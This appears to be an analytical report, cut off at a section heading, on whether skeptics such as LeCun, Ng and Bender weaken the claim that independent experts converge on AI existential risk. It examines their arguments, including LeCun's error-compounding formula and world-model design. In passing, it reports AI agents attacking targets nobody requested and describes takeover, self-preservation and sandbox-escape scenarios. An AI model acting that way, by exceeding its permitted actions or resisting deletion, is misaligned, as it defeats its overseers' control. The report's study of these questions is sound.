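# Machine learning skeptics of AI existential risk as evidence against the claim that independent experts converge

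## What it means to say independent experts converge on AI risk

According to the convergence claim, the public should take existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) seriously because experts outside effective altruism, a movement that has put money and careers into the subject for years, came to that conclusion on their own. Other experts with just as little connection to the movement reject the conclusion. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, one of three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique underneath today's AI systems. Andrew Ng and Melanie Mitchell, two computer scientists with long careers in the field, also reject it. How much their dissent should count depends on what "independent" means, and people on both sides use the word loosely.

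### Existential risk and effective altruism

Existential risk is the chance that a development causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. For example, people might survive but never again be able to decide anything important.

The usual account of AI existential risk starts from goals. *Are AI existential risks real* (Brookings, 2025) retells an illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Engineers tell a machine far more capable than any person to make paper clips. It takes resources from every other activity, works out that people might try to stop it, and begins to treat them as a threat. The danger comes from the machine's ability and its badly specified task, not from any hostility built into it. The alignment problem is the difficulty of giving a system goals that match what its makers want. Brookings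 set out this argument but, in July 2025, judged the prospect remote and other harms more urgent.

Concern about AI risk predates any movement devoted to it. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell publicly warned about superintelligent systems.

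Effective altruism began as a way of giving to charity. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). AI came in largely through the movement's "longtermists", who make protecting future generations from catastrophe a top priority (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). They reason that trillions of people may live in the future, so an event that ends humanity would be far worse than any harm to the eight billion alive today. AI is still only part of the movement's work, and Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health and development has for many years received much more money (*Under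 fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

Still, effective altruism has reached far into the AI industry. Scribner writes that Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a harsh critic of the movement, writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that its career-advice organization, 80,000 Hours, has for years urged bright young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. In a leader that the Hindustan Times carried as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, The Economist credits effective altruists with helping to start both OpenAI and Anthropic.

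Critics object that if one movement pays for research posts, steers recruits into the companies and then publicizes their warnings, a thousand worried researchers may all be repeating one opinion. LeCun holds a version of this view. He told Forlini in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and he made clear that he meant EA. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

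The most detailed version comes from The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to effective altruism (EA). In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, it traced the support behind a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organize the letter. A leader of one had held an account on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, since 2015 and had spoken at an EA conference. Two funders of the other had ties to Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and prominent EA donor. These links are evidence about who organized the letter, but they don't establish why 1,300 people signed it.

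Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended an EA conference in New York in October 2026, praised the movement to AFP, saying that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. If he is right, EA influenced nearly everyone who now worries about AI, at least by bringing the question to their attention. That would strongly support critics who doubt that experts reached their concerns independently.

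### The convergence claim in premise form

The convergence claim is the reply to this objection. In numbered steps it runs as follows:

1. Experts outside EA have come to judge existential risk from AI large enough to deserve priority now.
2. No common cause explains their agreement. (A common cause is an influence, such as an employer, a funder or a professional culture, that produces the same opinion in several people.)
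3. Therefore their agreement is evidence that the risk is real.

If the experts did not copy one another, and no shared influence pushed them the same way, the most likely remaining explanation for their agreement is that they observed the same facts. Such agreement raises the probability that the risk is real, but someone who thought the danger tiny beforehand could accept all three steps and still think it small.

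Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* is the closest published statement of the claim, though it was written to answer the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or win rules that shut out competitors. It argues that experts with no company affiliation are just as concerned, citing evidence that includes a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, and a list of people who left the companies to warn the public. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI.

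Resignations from AI companies are good evidence against the charge that warnings about AI risk are corporate hype. They are much weaker evidence against the objection that the warnings reflect the influence of effective altruism (EA), because someone who resigns from OpenAI gives up a salary but keeps the same friends and intellectual influences. Answering that objection requires showing that the worried experts are independent of the movement as well as the companies, and for former employees this takes evidence beyond their resignations.

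Sources can easily agree without being independent. Suppose ten newspapers report that a dam has burst. If all ten printed the same wire story, a reader has only one independent report, and if the agency's correspondent misheard a local official, all ten are wrong. If two of the ten had instead sent their own reporters, who saw the water come through, the same ten newspapers would give the reader three independent reports, one from the agency and two from witnesses.

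Experts can be independent in this sense even if they have read the same book. A reporter may drive to a dam only because she saw a wire story about it, but her report still counts separately if she looked for herself and would have written something else had the dam been intact. Similarly, an expert who first met the argument in Bostrom's book can add evidence by testing it against what she knows of AI systems, provided she was willing to reject it. EA may have introduced her to the question, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it also gave her the answer, because few experts leave a record of how they changed their minds.

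### Where the skeptics come in

In this report, a skeptic is an expert who thinks that existential risk from AI is negligible or that no one can give a defensible probability for it. Skeptics bear on the convergence claim in two ways.

The count should include experts outside EA who considered the danger and did not become concerned. Anyone who collects only the worried experts will find agreement whatever the facts are. Step 1 is true even if very few outside experts are worried, so it doesn't show the balance of opinion.

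Skeptics of AI existential risk must pass the same test of independence as worried researchers. If four newspapers deny that a dam has burst, and all four rely on a press release from the company that owns it, the reader has one denial, from a party with money at risk. Skeptics have employers, funders and professional loyalties too. A reader miscounts the evidence by discounting worried researchers for their effective altruism connections while taking skeptics at face value, or by doing the reverse.

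The smallest case is that of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. Hinton and Bengio are concerned experts, meaning they judge existential risk from AI large enough to deserve priority now. But LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

Hinton made his concern public in 2023, when he resigned from Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI (Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. On the BBC's *Newsnight* on September 9, 2026, he called an estimate above 10% for the next decade "not unreasonable".

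Bengio turned to public advocacy in the same year. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His reason, according to Brookings, is that a generally intelligent system will form its own subgoals while pursuing whatever goal people set, and the subgoal he fears most is its own survival.

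Hinton and Bengio are about the best examples a defender of the convergence claim could cite. Both had made their names long before Giving What We Can existed, so the movement did not launch their careers. But Bengio signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, which has EA links through its co-founder Tallinn. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, places Tallinn firmly in the EA camp. Bengio's signature does not show where his opinion came from. Hinton and Bengio have also known each other for decades, and they spoke out within months of each other, soon after ChatGPT's release surprised the public. That timing is consistent with separate responses to the same new evidence, but also with conversations between two old colleagues.

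LeCun saw the same systems as the other two prize winners and had much the same training, having worked under Hinton as a young researcher. What the three have in common cannot explain why they disagree. Astral Codex Ten gives him one parenthetical sentence, roughly that he runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. The company is worth mentioning because he could gain or lose money, position or reputation depending on which view prevails. That is a reason to examine his testimony more closely, but a poor reason to leave him out. On the most generous reading, the three prize winners supply two independent reports of danger and one of safety, which is thin evidence of convergence.

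### Why the dispute sharpened in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, in a thread that Zeteo reproduced in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was right and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that current models pose no such threat, as the International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI systems had begun to help build their successors,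 and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with him, according to The Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. President Trump called the whole thing a hoax, and the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The origin of the warnings had become a political question, so it mattered much more whether anyone outside effective altruism had reached them independently.

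Coxon's warning adds little evidence that experts reached the same conclusion independently. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent part of his twenties among London's "rationalists", a community that prizes explicit reasoning and overlaps with EA, according to the profile that the Hindustan Times ran as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Goertzel adds that an EA-linked foundation gave Coxon a scholarship in 2022, though Goertzel heard this second hand and calls the exact sum gossip. Money does not explain the warning, since Coxon told Axios that he left after four months and Anthropic's stock vests only after six, as Mint reported in *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He may be entirely sincere and may also be right.

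Removing him from the tally does not lower the risk either, because a bad argument for a danger does not change how large the danger is. The Talking Points Memo article *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* called the popular versions of these philosophies a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, but it also warned against concluding that AI is therefore fine.

Judging how much the skeptics' dissent counts takes several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. The first is to settle who qualifies as an independent skeptic. The second is to establish what each skeptic denies, because two people can both dismiss talk of extinction while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The third is to estimate how common the view is among the thousands of researchers who never give interviews. After that, one can look for shared causes of the skeptics' views and compare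 both sides' predictions with events. The last step is to combine the conflicting testimony, giving less weight to opinions that share a source.

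## Deciding who counts as an independent skeptic

Four tests separate an independent skeptic from someone who just dismisses talk of doom:

1. The person does research on AI. Whether AI could end humanity depends partly on what these systems can do and how they fail, and people who build or measure them know more about that than an attentive newspaper reader.
2. The person has no career, funding or organizational tie to EA. Such a tie gives the opinion a possible origin other than the facts.
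3. The person has published a reasoned view on existential risk itself. Large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, make odd mistakes, and a researcher can document them for years without taking any position on extinction.
4. Concerned experts pass the same three tests or drop out too. Otherwise the balance between the camps depends on which camp the examiner chose to examine.

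The expertise test is hard to apply because forecasting extinction requires knowing both how neural networks learn and how governments would react to a dangerous one. Someone can know the first without knowing the second. That is a reason to try a looser version of the test as well as a strict one.

Skeptics pass a test for ties to effective altruism (EA) almost automatically, because a movement that worries about AI has little reason to fund people who don't. Company funding is the equivalent problem for skeptics and needs a separate check. Hostility to EA can also shape an opinion, and a search for ties won't detect it.

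### Who the thirteen people are

LeCun built neural networks at Bell Labs that read handwritten bank checks. He later spent twelve years at Meta, at first as head of its AI laboratory, and left in 2025 to start his own company. Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford, co-founded Google's deep-learning group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Rodney Brooks ran the AI laboratory at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuums.

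Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote her doctorate on a program that makes analogies. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, first became known for identifying individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Sayash Kapoor worked on AI at Facebook before he became Narayanan's doctoral student, and the two co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. François Chollet wrote Keras, a widely used neural network library, shortly before he joined Google in 2015. He later designed the ARC puzzles, which test whether an AI system can handle unfamiliar problems.

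Gary Marcus is a retired psychology professor from New York University who sold a machine-learning start-up to Uber in 2016. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on LLMs she had written with Bender and others. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute.

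Among the researchers concerned about existential risk, Hinton taught at the University of Toronto, worked for Google for a decade and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Bengio founded Mila, Montreal's AI research institute, and in 2025 started LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, with money from Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

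### A strict rule and a loose rule

Under the strict rule, a person must have worked mainly in AI research and stated a position on existential risk as a whole. Any EA-linked money disqualifies them, even if it went to an institution they run. Under the loose rule, a person can come from a neighboring field if their research covers AI systems. EA-linked money to an institution doesn't disqualify someone who made a career elsewhere, and a skeptic need only reject one necessary step of the argument, or its whole framing.

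| Person | AI research | Known link to EA | View on existential risk | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes | | Does not worry "at all" | In | In |
| Ng | Yes | | Future too uncertain for useful concern | In | In |
| Mitchell | Yes | | Argued against the threat in a 2023 public debate | In | In |
| Narayanan | Yes | | No estimate reliable enough to guide policy | In | In |
| Kapoor | Yes | | Same, in joint work with Narayanan | In | In |
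| Brooks | Yes | | Fear rests on a confusion about recent progress | In | In |
| Chollet | Yes | | Rejected runaway self-improvement in a 2017 essay | Out | In |
| Marcus | Partly | Signed the 2023 pause letter | Rejects extinction by 2030 | Out | In |
| Bender | Partly | | Calls the scenario fiction | Out | In |
| Gebru | Yes | | Rejects the framing and the priorities | Out | In |
| Hinton | Yes | | Above 10% in a decade is "not unreasonable" | In | In |
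| Bengio | Yes | EA-linked donors to LawZero | Fears systems that pursue their own survival | Out | In |
| Russell | Yes | EA-linked money for his center | Has warned publicly since 2014 | Out | In |

An empty cell means the information is unknown, not that the answer is "none". Researchers often disclose a grant only in a paper's acknowledgments, so a fuller search could fill some of these cells.

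Chollet is not on the strict list because his essay disputes only one route to catastrophe, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. Gebru is not on it because her objections concern what people should worry about. In March 2023 she, Bender and two co-authors answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter with a joint statement, which Bender lists on her *Media* page. Someone can think existential risk distracts from present harm without having any view on how likely it is.

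The entries for Ng and Brooks draw on *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey written to refute the skeptics. According to the survey, Ng thinks the future is too uncertain for worries about AI risk to be useful and prefers clearly defined problems, while Brooks thinks people confuse real advances in one part of AI with the far harder job of building a machine with a will of its own. Opponents' summaries are a poor guide to the quality of an argument, but they are enough to establish that both men have taken a position.

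### Marcus

Marcus shows why doubts about LLMs and doubts about existential risk need to be counted separately. He is among the best-known critics of LLMs, but he also signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he told a Senate committee that the United States needed an agency to oversee AI.

In September 2026, after the Coxon resignation, he wrote that AI was not going to kill everyone by 2030 and complained of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", according to Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026). In the same piece he said that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, and he welcomed a senator's letter demanding answers from OpenAI about its security lapses. The quotations are second hand, from a site hostile to the warnings, but they fit his record.

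His support for regulation doesn't settle which camp he belongs in, since a person can want strict rules only because of fraud, bias or hacking. The date matters more, because rejecting extinction by 2030 is compatible with a 5% chance by 2100, which few people would call negligible. The strict rule therefore leaves him out of both camps, while the loose rule makes him a skeptic because of his tone. A reader who gave more weight to the pause letter could reasonably move him to the other side.

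### Russell

Russell's center opened in 2016 with more than $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. On a plain reading of the EA test, he fails.

But he had warned the public about superintelligent systems in 2014, so the grant can't have convinced him. More likely, the funder picked him because he already held that view. The same problem arises with other researchers. Those who become convinced of the danger and want to study it will look for funding, and EA-linked donors have supplied much of the money for that work. Excluding everyone who took such money therefore removes concerned experts partly because they are concerned, while skeptics have no reason to apply for it.

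The timing doesn't fully establish Russell's independence. Max Tegmark, who joined him in the 2014 warning, co-founded the Future of Life Institute that same year, so Russell was in contact with people close to the movement before any grant arrived. The loose rule is probably fairer for him and Bengio, since both already had long careers, but it leaves open how much they learned from colleagues whom the movement did influence.

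### Bender

TIME reports that Bender, who is primarily a linguist, doesn't consider herself an AI researcher, but few people outside computer science are closer to the systems in question. She directs a master's program in computational linguistics and holds an affiliate post in computer science, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emily M. Bender*. The University of Washington's *Emily M. Bender* lists natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, first among her areas of expertise.

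The title of Bender's 2023 op-ed, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, makes her view on existential risk clear. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both tell a story in which an all-powerful machine is inevitable and close. She calls this story fiction that helps companies sell their products.

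Bender's expertise supports only part of her skepticism. As a linguist, she can explain why readers imagine a mind behind fluent text when, in her view, there is none. But Bostrom's paper-clip machine needs only to be good at getting things done, not to have a mind in that sense. Bender says such competence is imaginary too, which is a forecast about engineering, and there she has no more authority than other well-informed outsiders.

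### Pinker

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and best-selling author, may be the most widely read skeptic outside computing. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he recalls doubting AI existential risk scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In autumn 2026, Scott Alexander, who blogs at Astral Codex Ten, challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and the two argued in print.

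Steven Pinker fails the expertise test under both rules. In 1988 he co-wrote a critique of an early neural network that learned English past tenses, but AI has not been his main research subject since. He also supervised Gary Marcus's doctorate, so a tally that included both men would count one intellectual lineage twice.

Psychology is still relevant to Pinker's main argument, that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superhuman machines. He argues that any real system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers partly with psychologists' own findings. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, he writes, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. He adds that a single factor accounts for about 80% of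 the differences in benchmark scores among AI systems. This evidence weakens the claim that "more intelligent" has no useful meaning for machines, but it doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiment, because a system that is good at many kinds of problems can still have to wait for laboratory results.

Leaving Pinker out of the count doesn't refute his arguments. Credentials matter when readers have to take someone's word for a conclusion, but readers can check a fully stated argument themselves.

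### How the news picks its experts

Bender objects to how journalists choose which experts the public hears from. Philip Ball reports in Prospect that she has lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". He adds that reporters covering Coxon mostly assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Bender has also told journalists, in a social-media thread, that large computers, advanced mathematics and venture capital don't put anyone's claims beyond challenge.

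Bender's most detailed example is *The AI Doc*, a film that premiered at Sundance and for which she gave an interview. She and Decca Muldowney describe it in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026). The director, Daniel Roher, seems to have drawn most of his experts from TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI. He talks first to people who expect catastrophe, then to people who expect great benefits, then to a group meant to help him steer between the two, and finally to the chief executives of the AI companies. Much of the footage of the third group comes from interviews the audience has already seen. Bender objects that the two extremes make the question whether the coming supermachine is good or bad, which leaves little room to ask whether anyone is building one.

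She is not a neutral witness, since she appeared in a film she dislikes and was on the TIME list. But Felix Simon, who studies news coverage of AI, has noticed something similar. He told Straight Arrow News, in *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Skeptics do still get a hearing. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that many experts see warnings of existential risk as misplaced, or at least premature, and it quoted Bender.

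Insiders have a real advantage because they see unreleased models months before anyone else. A broader idea of expertise would also help both sides, not only the skeptics. Muldowney and Bender praise a rival film, *Ghost in the Machine*, for interviewing three dozen experts from many fields. An editor who consults linguists and historians on that principle has no good reason to refuse philosophers, so Bostrom and Ord would count as experts too, even if their ties to the movement rule them out as independent ones.

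Fame distorts the list of thirteen above in the same way, because reporters call everyone on it. Editors probably prefer guests with firm positions, so a researcher who thinks the danger is real but small, or who hasn't made up her mind, seldom becomes well known for saying so.

### The recount

Under the strict rule, six skeptics remain (LeCun, Ng, Mitchell, Narayanan, Kapoor and Brooks) against one concerned expert, Hinton. Under the loose rule, all ten skeptics and all three concerned experts remain, which lowers the ratio from 6:1 to about 3.3:1. Counting Marcus as concerned rather than skeptical would make it 9:4.

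None of these figures is an estimate of opinion in the field. The list started with ten prominent critics and added three concerned experts for comparison, so skeptics were bound to outnumber them, and one more concerned expert with a record like Hinton's would halve the strict ratio. The recount does measure how much the rule matters. Moving from the loose rule to the strict one removes four of the ten skeptics and two of the three concerned experts. The strict rule excludes both of those concerned experts because of money.

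Applying the strict rule to only one side changes the ratio much more. The ratio is 10 to 1 with the strict rule for concerned experts and the loose one for skeptics, and 2 to 1 with the rules reversed. A writer could defend each decision behind either tally, and a reader who saw only one tally would have no way to notice the problem.

Filling in the empty cells could also change the ratio. If a search found EA-linked grants for two of the six strict skeptics, the ratio would drop to 4 to 1. If it found one for Hinton, no concerned expert would be left to compare the skeptics with.

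Sorting people by their opinion of LLMs makes the count even worse. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, disputes a scheme by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who divided AI's critics into those who think it is real and dangerous and those who think it is fake and useless. LeCun and Marcus fit neither group. LeCun, for example, thinks AI is real but isn't worried about extinction.

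The same mistake can happen with people who sound optimistic. When Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy describe the view that there is plenty of time to prepare, they cite Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, as saying that things have a 90% chance of going well by default. That leaves a 10% chance that they don't, which is close to the figure that made headlines when Hubinger gave it in September 2026. The two forecasts cover different outcomes and periods, but someone with Shah's view does not think the risk is negligible.

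## What Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng argue

LeCun and Ng both pass the strict test for an independent skeptic, and both dismiss the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Their reasons overlap so little that one argument could be right and the other wrong. LeCun argues from his theory of how intelligent machines will work, and he has designed one on paper. Ng argues mostly from how engineers made earlier dangerous machines safe.

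LeCun makes several independent claims, so each needs its own test. He says that LLMs can't reach human-level intelligence, that a different kind of machine could reach it safely, and that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone.

### Whether compounding errors doom LLMs

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and that the field needed a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). The companies whose employees warn about extinction are building LLMs, so if LLMs stall well below human ability, warnings about the next few years lose most of their basis.

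His best-known argument is a short calculation. An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it picks each token by looking at the text so far, including its own earlier output. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, drew all possible answers as a branching tree in which the correct ones fill a small part. He used e for the probability that any given token takes the answer out of that part. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

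P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no error. For a 10,000-token answer, the chance is about one in 22,000. LeCun concluded that LLMs that generate answers one token at a time were "doomed" and that only a major redesign would help.

The multiplication is right, but it assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step and that a model can never recover from a mistake.

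In practice, errors cluster in certain answers. Suppose a model misunderstands one request in ten and makes 100 mistakes in that 1,000-step answer, but makes none in the other nine answers of the same length. Its average error rate is 1% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts a flawless answer about once in 23,000 attempts, but this model gives one nine times out of ten.

Recovery matters even more. A programmer makes mistakes all day and still finishes long projects, because she runs the program, sees it fail and fixes it. If a system catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the formula becomes (1 − e(1 − c))^n. With e still at 0.1%, repairing 99% of errors raises the chance of success at 10,000 steps from 0.005% to about 90%. The decline is still exponential, so LeCun is right that any constant rate of unrepaired errors will ruin a long enough task. But that is equally true of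 people, and what matters in practice is how long a task can get before it happens.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has measured something close to this. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to a fifth, but the rise is still about seventyfold. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks can't reliably measure beyond that point.

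LeCun's formula is consistent with these results only if the rate of unrepaired errors per hour of work also fell about seventyfold. The formula shows that long tasks are hard at a fixed error rate, but LeCun's argument requires that the rate can't fall far enough to make them feasible, and the formula gives no reason for it to stop falling at any particular level.

METR's results have limits too. Success half the time is a low standard for work such as running a power station. Errors are also unusually easy to correct in software because a broken program usually fails visibly, while a bad business strategy may look fine for a year.

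A defender of LeCun could also argue that he didn't have today's agents in mind. These agents run programs, read the error messages and try again, and in 2023 he listed tool use among the things LLMs did badly. Perhaps an LLM inside such a loop is the redesign he asked for. That reading would make his calculation consistent with the success of today's agents, but not his conclusion, because the companies built those agents out of LLMs.

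### The four-year-old and the dishwasher

Another of LeCun's reasons for expecting LLMs to stall comes from comparing a model's training text with what a small child sees. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI” tuyên bố* gives the figures. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or very roughly 100 terabytes, which a person would need several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has also taken in about 100 terabytes. LeCun infers that a model cannot reach human-level intelligence from text alone, however much it gets.

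The comparison treats all bytes as equally informative. A child sees nearly the same thing from one tenth of a second to the next, so the useful content is far smaller than the raw total. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, reason and plan.

His argument is stronger on physical skill. In his MIT slides, he pointed out that a ten-year-old can learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher in minutes, and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no robot could match either. In April 2026 he was still telling audiences that current systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

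AI systems' difficulty with physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher is a real gap, but it is a weak reason to feel safe, because much of what worried experts fear would happen inside computers. A system with this limitation may still be able to break into a bank's network.

Even if LeCun is right about LLMs, he has only shown that the danger is further away. In the MIT slides he wrote that there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, and he guessed that human-level AI was years to decades off. At Brown he said that, at best, researchers might be confident within five years that they were on a good path. Someone who expects superhuman machines this century needs a further argument for not worrying about them, and LeCun has two.

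### Safety by design

LeCun described his alternative to LLMs in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Its central part is a world model, a learned internal simulation of how the environment changes after an action. The system would use it to plan as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions.
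3. The world model predicts the state that each action would lead to.
4. Cost modules score the predictions. A task cost measures how far the final state is from the goal, and guardrail costs penalize dangerous states anywhere along the way.
5. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost is as low as it can get, carries out the first step or steps, and starts again.

The system chooses actions a₀, a₁, … to minimize T(s_N) + ΣG(s_t), where T is the task cost of the final state s_N and G is the guardrail cost of each predicted state s_t. The world model calculates each state from the previous state and the action taken. Engineers have long used the same procedure, called model predictive control, to run industrial equipment.

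LeCun's example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the system plans in large steps, such as reaching the airport. Reaching the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level, so a plan to reach Paris by stealing a car would score badly before the system did anything.

Companies, by contrast, make LLMs safe by training them with human feedback until harmful answers become rare. Nothing in an LLM's basic design predicts what an answer will lead to and checks it first. LeCun told the audience at Brown that almost none of today's agents can foresee the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". His system would predict those results before acting. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that one part of the cost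 module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired so that training can't alter it, while a second part learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Training could therefore make the system better at predicting trouble without changing what counts as trouble.

The outcome then depends on what the designers hard-wire. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that a guardrail against hitting pedestrians is fairly easy to write, but nobody knows how to write a cost function that covers all the ways of harming people, including fraud, manipulation and damage that appears years later. LeCun has said the design could produce AI that is controllable and even kind. According to the critique, that is possible only if somebody solves the hard technical problem of writing such a function for the intrinsic cost module.

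The planning step makes the gap worse. The actor searches through many plans for the one with the lowest score. If the guardrail wrongly scores a few harmful plans as harmless, and one of them also has the lowest task score, the search will tend to find it. According to the slides, minimizing the costs "gives guarantees", but it guarantees only a low score. A low score means the plan is safe only when the costs measure harm correctly and the world model predicts correctly.

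LeCun put these difficulties on his own list of unsolved problems, which includes learning the cost modules, planning with an inaccurate world model, and preventing bad plans in situations the system knows little about. His claim that such machines can be safe therefore describes a reasonable research program, but not yet a result. He proposes to solve these problems through trial and error in sandboxes, sealed environments where a system can fail without affecting the outside world. That works only if the sandboxes contain the system, and he told Forlini in October 2026 that the ones OpenAI used were "leaky and horribly designed".

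### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

LeCun's remaining claim would apply to any kind of AI. He made it with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They write that intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, but that it doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection gave them that goal long before any of them were intelligent. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

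LeCun and Zador support this by comparing species. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

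The essay's claim is narrower than its title suggests. LeCun and Zador reject one route to existential catastrophe, in which machines take over of their own accord. The worst case they describe is a third world war fought by armies of superintelligent robots, with humans in command and to blame, and such a war could also meet the definition of an existential catastrophe.

There are also two problems with the premise that AI never evolved. The first is that LLMs learn by imitating the writing of humans, who did evolve. LeCun complains in his 2023 slides that LLMs "mimic behaviors from the training set", and that set contains many examples of fear of death and hunger for power. A model could copy such behavior without having any instinct behind it. The second is that future AI might evolve. Quillette (2026), in an article arguing that AI is *not* about to go feral, cites the biologists Eörs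 Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it matched human intelligence. If programs could copy themselves with small variations, the ones that were hardest to delete would become the most common, even if no designer wanted that.

### The 2019 exchange with Russell and Bengio

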